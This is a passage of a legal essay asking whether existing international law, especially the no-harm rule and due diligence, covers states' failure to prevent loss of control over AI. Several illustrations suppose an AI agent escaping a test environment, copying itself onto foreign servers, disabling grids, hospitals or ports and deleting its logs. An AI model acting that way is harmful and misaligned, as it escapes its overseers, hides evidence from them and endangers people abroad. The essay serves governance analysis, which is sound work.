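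Chesterman imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would enforce the red lines. Under the IAEA system, countries without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting checks that they are not building bombs. An AI agency could offer access to AI on similar terms. It would also develop safety standards, collect information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. Governments might not volunteer news of an emergency, just as the Soviet Union did not after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. States adopted a treaty on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and Chesterman expects them to adopt something similar after the first true AI emergency, if they have not already done so.

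Chesterman concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and dangerous AI may be neither. The IAEA also has no enforcement powers of its own and has had to turn to the UN Security Council in extreme cases. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about checking compliance. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

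In 2021 Chesterman wrote that AI posed no threat comparable to nuclear weapons, and that agreement would be difficult without such a threat. Views have since shifted. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal work. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* describes a call for international red lines that could lead to a binding treaty. They would cover dangers such as AI that replicates itself without human oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would apply above a threshold of computing power and rely on audits and a network of national AI safety institutes.

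The most far-reaching proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, which would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Because nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, the draft also forbids activities that materially advance towards it. This would fill a gap in existing law, because due diligence requires a state to manage a dangerous activity carefully, and only a very bold interpretation could turn that duty into a ban.

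China formally proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and the Völkerrechtsblog essay suggests a design for one. States would set it up through a framework convention, and it would cover only civilian AI and run a system for reporting incidents. The essay borrows one idea from the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose members must announce any departure from its standards. That requirement has encouraged compliance without sanctions because governments can see what the others are doing. But excluding military AI would leave out some of the systems whose escape from human control could be most dangerous.

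Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that new treaties would help much, because they put obligations on states while a handful of companies hold most of the power. Some of those companies have more resources than the countries they operate in. Chesterman (2025) has also moved in this direction, and in the essay's abstract (International Law Reporter, 2025) stresses the growing imbalance between public governance and private control.

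This objection applies to existing law as much as to new law, since the no-harm rule also works through governments. An agency with inspectors could reduce the problem for countries that lack the expertise to supervise AI companies themselves. It would help less with the leading developers, because it could enter their data centres only with the host states' consent.

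## Does the duty reach this kind of harm?

If the no-harm rule covers loss of control, international law already has a rule for this risk, though it may be vague or hard to enforce. The early cases concerned fumes drifting over a border and mines in a channel. An escaped AI agent might cause harm through code and in every country at once. Experts dispute how that harm would come about, and several companies might have contributed to it. Each of these features gives a government some reason to argue that the rule does not apply.

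The best recent evidence is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, because governments raised objections there that closely resemble several of these. But the Court was addressing environmental harm, so anyone who applies its answers to AI has to justify the comparison.

### Physical consequences

The 2001 articles on prevention cover only activities that risk causing significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. For example, the articles do not apply if a central bank raises interest rates and this bankrupts exporters in a neighbouring country.

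The Commission also wanted a close link between the activity and the harm, so the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. In its example, the articles can cover the danger that a stockpile of weapons will blow up by accident, because the stored materials are explosive. They do not cover the danger that somebody will use the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not by itself lead to war.

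Suppose an agent escapes from a company's test environment, reaches the control system of a foreign electricity grid and opens the circuit breakers. Factories stop, hospitals lose power and patients on ventilators die. The articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and the Commission requires a real detrimental effect that can be measured objectively. The deaths and stopped factories easily meet that definition and are very different from the effects of a change in interest rates.

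It is harder to link the harm to a physical quality of AI development. Supporters of the gap view can point out that a model is dangerous because of what it can work out and do, not because of a physical property like the chemistry of explosives. Training a model uses electricity and gives off heat, but neither opened the circuit breakers. On this reading, AI development lacks the necessary physical quality, regardless of how many people die.

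The best reply is that, with the same stockpile example, the Commission was separating a danger that depends on someone's later decision to attack from a danger inherent in the stockpile itself. Deliberate misuse of AI resembles the first because a person has to choose it. Loss of control is more like the accidental explosion, because the company built the agent's ability to break into computers and no human has to decide to use it against anyone. This reading fits the purpose of the limit, and a court could reasonably adopt it for failing grids and disabled hospitals. But it treats a software ability as if it were a physical property, which the Commission did not do in 2001.

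The articles probably do not cover purely digital damage, such as the agent deleting a foreign tax authority's records but leaving its computers in working order. A lawyer might argue that deletion changes the physical state of a disk. But so does an electronic bank transfer, and on that argument the articles would cover the monetary policies that the Commission wanted to leave out. Deleting hospital records could still qualify if it led doctors to give patients the wrong treatment.

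The articles also fit poorly with one of the gravest outcomes, in which people survive but never regain control. The Commission's examples of harm involve things such as health, industry, property and agriculture, and losing self-government is not obviously the same kind of harm. A disaster on that scale would probably also cause a lot of ordinary damage, and a claim would have to be based on that damage.

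The limit may not be part of customary law, since a wish to keep a drafting project manageable does not imply that states owe each other no care over other harms. Costa Rica officially holds that the duty extends beyond the environment and covers non-physical harm, including harm through or to information and communications technologies, but one government's position is not enough to make custom. A lawyer who relies on a broader customary duty also loses some of the support of the 2001 articles, because the Commission wrote their detailed provisions on authorisation and risk assessment for physical hazards.

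Two other duties avoid the problem. The Corfu Channel duty concerns states' rights, so it could apply to the deleted tax records, but only if the home state knew or should have known what was happening. The duty to protect life could apply to the hospital deaths, because Druzin and colleagues expressly extend it to an AI system that people no longer control.

### Harm to everyone, including the home state

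The International Law Commission's articles define cross-border harm as harm in places under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the one where the activity takes place, whether or not the two states share a border. The articles leave out activities that can cause harm only at home, so they would not cover an AI system that could damage only its own country's hospitals. A worldwide disaster is not excluded just because it would also harm the home state.

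In the climate proceedings, some governments argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm covered only direct harm from one state to another, and that climate change was too global and cumulative to count. The Court disagreed, according to the text published by the United Nations. It relied on its 1996 statement that states must respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty also applies to global environmental concerns. The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée welcomes this conclusion in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), noting that all of the Court's earlier judgments on the rule arose from cross-border disputes.

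Supporters of the gap view can answer that the Court could take this step only because it was dealing with the environment. The atmosphere and the high seas are shared, and lawyers had already written separate rules for them. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, noted in a 2025 resolution that the 2001 articles address harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, while the International Law Commission's 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere also address global degradation. No comparable text treats human control over AI as something all states share.

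That is a fair objection to copying the Court's reasoning, but the argument for AI depends less on this step than the argument for climate change did. A worldwide AI disaster would largely be many cross-border harms at once. If an agent developed in one country disabled hospitals in 50 others, each of the 50 would have suffered a familiar type of harm and would not have to prove that humanity had a common interest in preventing it. The 2001 articles even partly cover the high seas, since they apply to damage to other states' ships and platforms there, as the Institut de Droit International (2023) observed in a preparatory report.

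A more practical difficulty is that software can move between countries. An agent might copy itself from the country where a company was testing it to rented servers in two others, and cause the damage from there. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, doubts that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence suits problems such as those in cyberspace. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), he asks the Commission to decide whether due diligence is about territory and relations between neighbours, or about how states should behave more generally.

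*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sets out two practical conditions: a state should have power over the source of the risk, and should be aware of the risk or anticipate it. At first, the two countries with the rented servers would probably not know that the agent was there. The country where the company was testing the agent could meet both conditions, but perhaps only until the escape, because the country might have no power over the copies afterwards. The duty is therefore most useful if it applies to the testing. The 2001 articles allow this because they apply before any harm crosses a border.

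### A risk whose probability is disputed

After an accident, a government that had failed to supervise its AI developers would probably say that it could not have known of the risk. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary gives this defence some support. The Commission wrote that the degree of harm should itself be foreseeable, and that the occurrence of harm does not prove that the risk was recognisable beforehand. Some experts do not believe that AI could escape human control on a catastrophic scale. The government could say that it had listened to them, and that believing the wrong experts is not negligence.

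But the Commission's test is what a properly informed observer would know. Anyone who follows the debate about AI knows that some serious researchers consider a catastrophe possible and that others do not. That person knows the harm is possible, though not how likely it is. Expert doubt alone would not justify a government in ignoring the danger.

In 2025, the Court made the defence harder to use. It said in its opinion that due diligence requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to judge how probable and how serious a harm is. It also endorsed the view, from the 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, that a state breaches the duty if it ignores plausible signs of a risk. A state that lacks the capacity to obtain or act on the science may have an excuse. The countries that host the leading AI developers can hardly claim that excuse, and if they said they had never investigated,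 they would be close to admitting a breach.

How much a state must do is a separate question, and the Court, like the Commission, expects more care as the danger increases. For climate change it called the standard "stringent" and required heightened vigilance. States must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies, and must monitor whether these work. They must also assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states.

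The Court based this stringent standard on unusually strong science. It described the character of the climate risk as "indisputably established", relying on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. It added that every state contributes to the risk and suffers from it. When it discussed states' duty under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions, it also justified strictness on the ground that the expected damage grows with every increment of warming.

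The risks of AI are less well understood than those of climate change. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's work, but experts still disagree about whether the worst outcomes are plausible. Nobody can say how much a given improvement in a model raises the chance that people will lose control of it, whereas climate scientists can estimate how much additional warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. Fewer states also contribute to the risk, since only some host companies that train the most advanced models, although all states could suffer from an accident.

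The Court's reasons for the stringent standard therefore do not extend to AI. Supporters of the sufficiency view can still argue for a high standard from the seriousness of the harm alone, much as the International Law Commission does for ultrahazardous activities. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have less evidence than in the climate case and would probably leave governments more freedom, though they would have the least freedom to make no effort to investigate the risk.

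What a state can foresee also changes over time. The International Law Commission noted that an earthquake can make a safe reservoir dangerous, and that new scientific knowledge might reveal a weakness in a trusted structure. The articles can then apply to an activity they did not cover before. Published AI incidents have a similar effect. A government could have called the danger speculative before any agent had broken out of a test environment. Now that agents have broken into outside computer systems, it can foresee more break-ins of the same general kind.

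Such incidents are weaker evidence about a permanent, worldwide loss of control, because many more things would have to go wrong first. A government could accept that it should have foreseen the theft of a database and still deny that it should have foreseen human extinction. The articles cover improbable disasters, which weakens this defence, but somebody still has to explain plausibly how the disaster might happen. A documented test or incident supports such an explanation better than general warnings from the heads of AI companies, though those warnings make it difficult for a government to say that nobody had raised the matter.

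Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely, because a state with greater technological capability should know more. On that approach, a government with its own AI testing institute would find it harder to plead ignorance than one that relied on news reports.

### Several causes of one disaster

A company in one country might publish a model, a second company elsewhere might turn it into an agent, and a third might run it on servers in yet another country. If the agent then disabled a foreign port, each of the three governments could blame the other two.

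Governments made a similar argument about greenhouse gases, and the Court did not accept it. It said that a risk of significant harm can arise from the cumulative effect of acts by several states and private actors, even when it is hard to identify any one state's share. States must also consider how activities interact, because some that are insignificant in isolation can have significant effects together. This reasoning suits AI well and would cover, for instance, the electricity-buying agents that cause harm only in combination.

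The Court also said that a state is responsible for breaching its duty even if the breach causes no harm. Causation matters only when an injured state asks for reparation. Brunnée explains in Völkerrechtsblog that some earlier judgments had seemed to make harm part of the breach, and that the 2025 opinion corrects this impression. A failure to assess a risk could therefore be a breach by itself. At least for environmental harm, the opinion is strong evidence against Coco and Dias's view that a state breaks the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred.

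The Court's distinction matters for AI because it makes a country responsible for supervising its developers badly even if, by luck, they cause no damage. Suppose five countries each host one developer, and assume, purely for illustration, that each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 4.9 per cent. If one system escapes, the other four countries have caused none of the damage. But if they supervised their developers as badly as the first country did, they have also breached the duty, and the law requires them to end the breach.

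Compensation is harder for an injured state to obtain. The Court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, which a court must establish in each case. It rejected both some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for climate damage and others' request that it presume causation. Other causes of the damage do not excuse a state. An injured state can bring a claim against each responsible state separately, and a court can divide responsibility for the damage among them.

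Dividing it would be harder in AI cases. The Court noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions, and even a rough calculation gives judges a starting point. There is no similar record for AI, and the contributions would often differ in kind. A country with 20 per cent of emissions has contributed twice as much as one with 10 per cent. But the damage in the port example required the model, the agent and the servers, and it is not clear what percentage of the damage to attribute to each.

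In other respects, causation may be easier to prove for AI than for climate change. Warming results from countless emissions over many decades, whereas an AI accident might leave a single trail in a few companies' logs. An injured state that obtained those logs could have better evidence than an island state has about the cause of a particular flood. Its evidence would be much weaker if the AI agent had deleted the logs or if many copies of the agent had acted together.

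Another difficulty is that machine-learning systems often use complex models whose internal processes are hard to understand, as Marques (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*. An injured state might be unable to explain why an agent attacked the port. But the Court requires a link between a government's failure and the damage, so the injured state would not necessarily need that explanation. It would need convincing evidence that proper supervision would have prevented the escape, which could be hard to provide when engineers disagree about which tests would have revealed the danger.

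### A general duty or an environmental one

Most of these answers come from an opinion about the environment. Penelope Ridings, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence since 2025, suggests two readings of the opinion's scope in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (2026). The Court may have opened the way to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or it may have confined due diligence to a standard of conduct that attaches to some other duty. On the second reading, a lawyer applying due diligence to AI would first have to find that other duty.

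The Court's explanation of the environmental duty provides good support for a general one. The judges traced the duty back to the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, not pollution, and took part of their explanation of due diligence from a judgment about genocide. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* interprets the opinion as accepting that due diligence is a general principle.

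However, the Court's conclusions on prevention all concern the environment. The judges also said that they were identifying existing obligations on climate change and could not anticipate future law. The genocide judgment shows that due diligence can serve as a standard in different fields, but it does not show that states owe a duty of prevention in every field, because a treaty already required them to prevent genocide. The judges in the climate case were asked only about climate change, so their silence about other kinds of harm is weak evidence for either side.

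The strongest objection to a broad reading comes from the law on cyber operations. The Lieber Institute quotes an account of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding guide to that law. The experts considered due diligence a general principle, but they recognised a more limited duty in cyberspace than the one that has arguably developed in environmental law. It did not require states to prevent harm or even monitor for it, and it applied only if the state knew of the operation. If that version governed AI, a government that chose not to monitor for harm would be in a much better legal position than under the Court's approach to climate change.

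The environmental version of the duty is a better model for AI development and testing than the cyber version, even though an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers resembles a cyber operation. Relatively few companies train the most advanced models, so a government can identify them, send inspectors and ask for test results, much as it would with a chemical works. The cyber version deals mainly with people who misuse networks, and a government could not watch all of those networks without intrusive surveillance. The cyber version fits better after an agent escapes, for countries that find a copy of it on their servers.

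Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty of prevention as its specific form in environmental law, and due diligence as the standard by which a court judges compliance. The threshold of significant harm and the requirement of an impact assessment would belong to the environmental form. Under this scheme, the no-harm rule could cover loss of control, but the detailed duties in the climate opinion would not automatically follow. Lawyers would have to show separately that each duty made sense for AI. Oyarzábal warns that carrying environmental rules into general law could distort them, and recalls that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, gave up its study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

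This scheme seems the most defensible reading of the evidence. The opinion makes it harder to argue that a danger is too global, too uncertain or too widely shared to fall under a duty of prevention, but it doesn't establish that such a duty exists for AI. A single general duty may not be necessary for every kind of case, since Coco and de Souza Dias, in *Cyber Due Diligence*, find a "patchwork" of protective obligations in existing law that can apply to cyber operations. But those obligations could easily fail to cover purely digital damage that the home state did not know about.

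The International Law Commission may eventually give an authoritative answer. The climate opinion has already influenced how the Commission framed two new topics, according to *In a general manner*, a reflection from the European Society of International Law. Ridings writes in *International Law Commission* that the UN General Assembly's legal committee scheduled its debate on the first due diligence report to begin on 26 October 2026. For the second report, Ridings needs examples of what states do in practice, and the UN has asked governments to send them. A government that thinks the duty covers its AI companies could include its AI laws in its reply.

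## Do states accept the duty, and have they said what it requires?

A customary duty exists only if states generally follow it and believe it binds them. Government statements about AI are therefore evidence of the law. A court would look for such evidence before declaring that the no-harm rule covers loss of control.

Governments disagree about whether a general rule of international law automatically applies in a new field. Some say it does unless states have made an exception, so the no-harm rule would cover AI even if no government had ever mentioned the two together. Others require evidence that states accept the rule in the new field. States have argued about this for years over cyberspace, which is the closest test for AI. In both fields, private actors can do serious damage abroad through code, and the injured state may have a claim only against a government that failed to stop them.

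### How due diligence became a voluntary norm

In 2013 a UN group of government-appointed experts agreed for the first time that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technology. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher's *International law* (2026), the experts specifically mentioned sovereignty, human rights and state responsibility, and set out some expectations about due diligence.

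Later groups separated binding law from voluntary norms. In 2015 the experts listed the legal principles they considered most important: the sovereign equality of states, peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on force, respect for human rights and non-intervention. They put due diligence among the voluntary norms instead. Under that norm, as UNIDIR quotes it, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving these technologies. The wording is very close to the International Court of Justice's in the Corfu Channel case, but the Court described an obligation and the experts wrote "should".

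The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applied. In 2021 another group explained what the norm expects. A state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or if another state has notified it in good faith. It should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity. The group added that a state need not monitor everything that happens on its networks.

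States have said more about what due diligence in cyberspace involves than about whether it is compulsory. The 2021 explanation would be useful after an AI agent escaped. If a government reported that an agent in a data centre abroad was attacking its hospitals, the host government could not reasonably ignore the report. But the norm would do little to prevent the escape, because it concerns wrongful acts that are already under way. It also fits AI awkwardly because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states can commit. The experts mentioned acts by non-state actors, so they evidently meant something broader, but they were thinking of people who misuse networks.

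### Binding for some states, voluntary for others

Finland, France and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding. The Dutch government said in 2019 that it regarded due diligence as an obligation in its own right, while acknowledging that not all countries agreed. Okwori reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom still describe it as voluntary.

These three governments have given different reasons, which matter more for AI than the labels. In 2020 Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, argued that a customary rule from the physical world does not automatically apply in cyberspace. In his view, it must first be shown that the older practice is closely related to the new activity, and that states did not accept the rule only for the field in which it arose. He found plenty of voluntary cooperation between states against cyberattacks, but no general belief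 that the law required it.

If a court applied this test to AI, the sufficiency view would be hard to defend, because a government could argue that it had accepted a demanding duty of prevention only for pollution. The test is probably too strict for very general rules. Nobody thinks that states had to accept the ban on force separately for each new weapon, and the Court's reasoning about nuclear weapons also counts against such a requirement. The test is more persuasive for detailed duties such as impact assessment, which states developed with factories and rivers in mind.

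The British government reasoned differently in 2021. It said that because states had called due diligence a non-binding norm, there was not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. But earlier that year, a working group open to all UN members had agreed that the norms do not replace or alter states' binding obligations. On that understanding, the existence of a voluntary norm should not count as evidence against a binding duty. The British argument still has some force, because governments that believed they were already bound could have written "must" and chose not to.

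Canada is better described as undecided. In 2022 it said that the voluntary norm did not rule out a binding customary rule and that it was still studying the matter.

More states seem to be accepting some version of the duty. *Agenda item 5*, from the digital diplomacy site Digital Watch, describes a European Union declaration on international law in cyberspace that covers due diligence. Every member state and several other countries support it. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to government legal advisers, Ridings (2025) observed that many national positions on cyberspace use the Corfu Channel wording. By the early 2000s, most scholars saw due diligence as only a standard for judging compliance with other duties, but Ridings thinks these positions have revived the older idea that it is a duty in its own right.

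UNIDIR still lists four basic questions as unresolved: whether the duty is legally binding, what conduct it requires, how much a state must know, and how serious the harm must be. A duty can be binding before states have settled all of its details, but with all four questions open, a government that wants to comply has little guidance.

### What governments mean by "existing law is enough"

Between 2021 and 2025, UN members debated cyberspace in another working group open to all of them. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe two camps that look much like the sufficiency view and the gap view. Israel, Japan, Australia, the Netherlands and the European Union, among others, wanted to concentrate on applying existing law. Others, including Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, saw gaps in that law created by the special features of digital technology and wanted new binding rules, possibly in a treaty.

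Israel and the Netherlands thus both considered existing law sufficient, although they disagree about whether due diligence is binding. The Dutch government holds that existing law includes a duty to act against harmful activity on one's territory, and the Israeli government does not. A government that says existing law is enough for AI may therefore mean that it already has demanding obligations, or that it has few and wants no more. Only the first meaning supports the sufficiency view.

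States in the second camp also differ in their views. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, China and Pakistan also reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. They asked for new rules but did not claim that none already existed. Brazil and the Philippines said the two approaches were compatible, because discussing how existing law applies could eventually lead states to negotiate new rules.

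The working group finished in July 2025 without settling much of this. Digital Watch reports that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed by how little the draft final report reflected the discussions of humanitarian law, state responsibility and due diligence. It also reports that France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand wanted to delete passages about developing new voluntary norms because they considered such work premature. Governments may likewise resist spelling out what AI due diligence requires, even in non-binding commitments.

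The working group discussed AI, though mostly not as something that might escape control. According to IISD, the group's final report notes a need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. The group's permanent successor held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. In UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary prepared with AI tools and then checked, states mainly describe AI as helping attackers find vulnerabilities, work faster and write convincing phishing messages. There was also a request not to duplicate UN discussions of AI governance elsewhere. That division of labour is sensible, but it means the diplomats with the most experience of cross-border harm through code may leave loss of control to other forums.

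### A proposed duty to monitor

The duty to monitor networks that Okwori proposed in November 2026 goes beyond what governments agreed in 2021. A court would be unlikely to find that states had accepted a duty of general monitoring, because their own experts had ruled it out.

It is easier to defend a narrower duty to watch a few especially dangerous places, such as the test environments of companies that train the most capable models. The 2021 language leaves room for this, but no group of states has yet said that the law requires it, so it is a plausible development of the duty rather than existing practice.

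The International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide gives little support to governments that treat due diligence as voluntary, though Okwori suggests they are following it. The Court said that a state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide but need not succeed. This obligation of conduct was binding, and the Court held that Serbia had broken it.

### The International Law Commission's project

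The International Law Commission might resolve some of these disagreements. One of its working groups recommended due diligence as a topic in 2024, and the full Commission adopted the topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work. The General Assembly took note of the decision that December (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*).

Ridings produced a first report in March 2026. It traces due diligence from the late nineteenth century to the present, reviews the International Law Commission's earlier work and identifies questions for later reports. According to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), members debated the report from 30 June to 6 July, Ridings summed up the debate the next day, and the Commission adopted its own chapter on the subject on 28 July.

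The members had still not settled whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a standard attached to other duties. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position. In the climate proceedings, most states had linked due diligence to primary duties. Several had also argued for a duty that extends beyond the environment and applies even to harm below the usual threshold of significance.

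If the Commission adopted that broad version, it would easily cover loss of control. A deleted tax database would no longer be a doubtful case, because the harm would not have to be environmental or significant. But governments argued for the broad version to win a case about climate change, and they may be less enthusiastic when the duty concerns their own technology companies. Oyarzábal also acknowledged that the Commission may find no general customary rule. Its work could still be useful then as a record of practice in particular regions and fields.

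In the 2025 talk, Ridings also said that if due diligence is a free-standing duty not to harm other states' rights, someone must say which rights trigger it. A right to be free from armed attack is an obvious candidate, but it is less clear whether states have a right to uninterrupted computing. Ridings also noted that the climate opinions called the standard "stringent" without explaining what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. A government might therefore require AI companies to test their models, which could satisfy an ordinary standard, without knowing whether a stringent one also requires it to repeat the tests itself.

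Another difficulty is fault, such as intent or negligence, which the Commission's articles on state responsibility do not make a general condition for breaking international law. Ridings asks whether due diligence reintroduces fault indirectly, since a state that fails to take reasonable care has in effect been negligent. If it does, a state injured by a loss of control would have to show what a careful government would have done, but it would probably have to show that anyway.

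The Commission has not made AI a separate part of the project. Oyarzábal lists four fields from the first report: environmental law, human rights, humanitarian law and cyberspace. Oyarzábal's own statement mentions cyberspace repeatedly but never mentions AI. A general rule could cover AI without mentioning it. But if the Commission relied mainly on practice concerning pollution and cyberattacks, governments could later argue about whether the rule suited AI development, much as they now argue about whether environmental duties suit cyberspace.

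The Commission's members serve as experts, so the reaction of governments matters more for custom than anything the members say. Governments respond mainly through the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which deals with legal questions and considers the Commission's report each autumn. The Commission's recent work on the immunity of officials shows that it can adopt an article without clear support from governments. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) describes a dispute over an article that removes immunity for certain international crimes, which the Commission provisionally adopted by 23 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. One opponent, the Russian member Evgeny Zagaynov, counted 54 delegations in the Sixth Committee, of which only 8 thought the article reflected customary law and 15 thought it did not. The paper's three writers were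 Zagaynov's assistants, so the count may be somewhat unfavourable to the article, but even then most of the delegations took neither side.

When the Commission worked on immunity, its members could not agree on whether to say that they were codifying existing law or proposing new law, though much depended on it. The same question will arise with due diligence. If the Commission declares that custom requires states to supervise dangerous technology, a court may well follow it. If it presents the duty as a development of the law, supporters of the gap view can say that even the experts thought states had not yet accepted it. An answer may take years. The Commission began its immunity project in 2007 and finished the articles only in 2026.

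### What states have said about AI

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they can be evidence of *opinio juris*. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of resolutions condemning the use of those weapons. It found that they did not prove a customary ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. A resolution is therefore stronger evidence when states adopt it with little opposition and its wording suggests that they are stating the law.

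The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. It covers only civilian uses. States affirmed that people's existing rights must be protected throughout the life of an AI system, and called on governments to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. These passages apply existing duties to a new technology. But the resolution only encourages states to promote the measures that would matter most for loss of control, such as testing for risks before deployment. It is therefore fairly good evidence that human rights law covers AI, but weak evidence that states think the law already requires them to supervise developers.

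In December 2024 a large majority of states approved a resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. The wording is partly circular, because it covers only matters that international law already governs. A government could vote for it without accepting that any particular rule applies to an AI system that escapes from a military laboratory.

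In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. This imposed no duty of care, but a government would find it harder to claim it did not know about a danger that the panel had described.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law binds the states that ratify it. Its negotiators wanted it to apply parties' existing human rights obligations to AI rather than create new human rights, and they included a clause preserving rights that people already have under other agreements. But it also contains procedural duties that few states could have said they owed before. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

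The convention is therefore good evidence that states can affirm old duties and accept new ones in the same text, but it is less useful against loss of control. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would probably cover an agent that breaks out of a test environment and disables a hospital. However, a company might reasonably believe beforehand that its test was safe, and its government might believe that the convention did not yet apply. Parties also have some choice over how they deal with private companies.

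### The autonomous weapons talks

States' longest-running discussion of human control over machines is the talks on autonomous weapons under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. Nobody in these talks seriously argues that no law applies to such weapons. In 2019 the participants agreed on guiding principles, among them that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

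In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to work out by consensus the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was due to bring its results to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Well over 100 states have supported a binding instrument, and the UN Secretary-General called for one by 2026.

Many of them favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulating the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate. The ban would mostly restate existing law, which already prohibits using such weapons. The regulations would add detail, some of it new. Supporters of a treaty can therefore say, without contradicting themselves, that the law already applies and that soldiers and engineers need more precise instructions.

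Russia opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons and regards existing humanitarian law as sufficient, but in the talks on cyberspace it is a leading advocate of new binding rules. Real differences between the two subjects may justify this. Still, the contrast suggests that a government's position on whether existing law is enough can reflect what it hopes to gain or avoid in a negotiation as much as its view of the law. A court should be cautious about treating a statement that existing law is sufficient, or that new rules are needed, as *opinio juris*.

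The talks also concern only weapons, so a state that accepts a duty to keep humans in control there has accepted a rule about the conduct of war. Supporters of the sufficiency view could cite that rule as an example of a wider principle, but they would need to explain why states that have argued for years about human control over weapons had accepted a similar duty for commercial software without discussing it.

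### The calls of autumn 2026

Governments and international officials spoke more directly about control of AI in November 2026. Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted countries to draw up a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was asking for something new, and he does not speak for any state, so his request is not state practice, although governments' replies to it could be.

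A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that nations agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham said in his office's announcement that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. This counts as a statement by a state, and Britain has an important AI industry. But Burnham presented these measures as something for nations to agree on, and governments don't usually describe duties they think they already have in that way.

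The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from the same month, contains actual commitments. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies' signatures do not create customary international law, which depends mainly on states. Neither the United States nor China signed. Their practice would matter most if hosting leading developers makes a state specially affected.

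A duty may still exist despite this, because states often negotiate about matters that the law already covers. For example, they put the long-standing immunity of envoys into a treaty in 1961 to make the details clear and uniform. A government can likewise believe that it must take care to prevent cross-border harm from AI and still want an agreement on how to test models or whom to warn.

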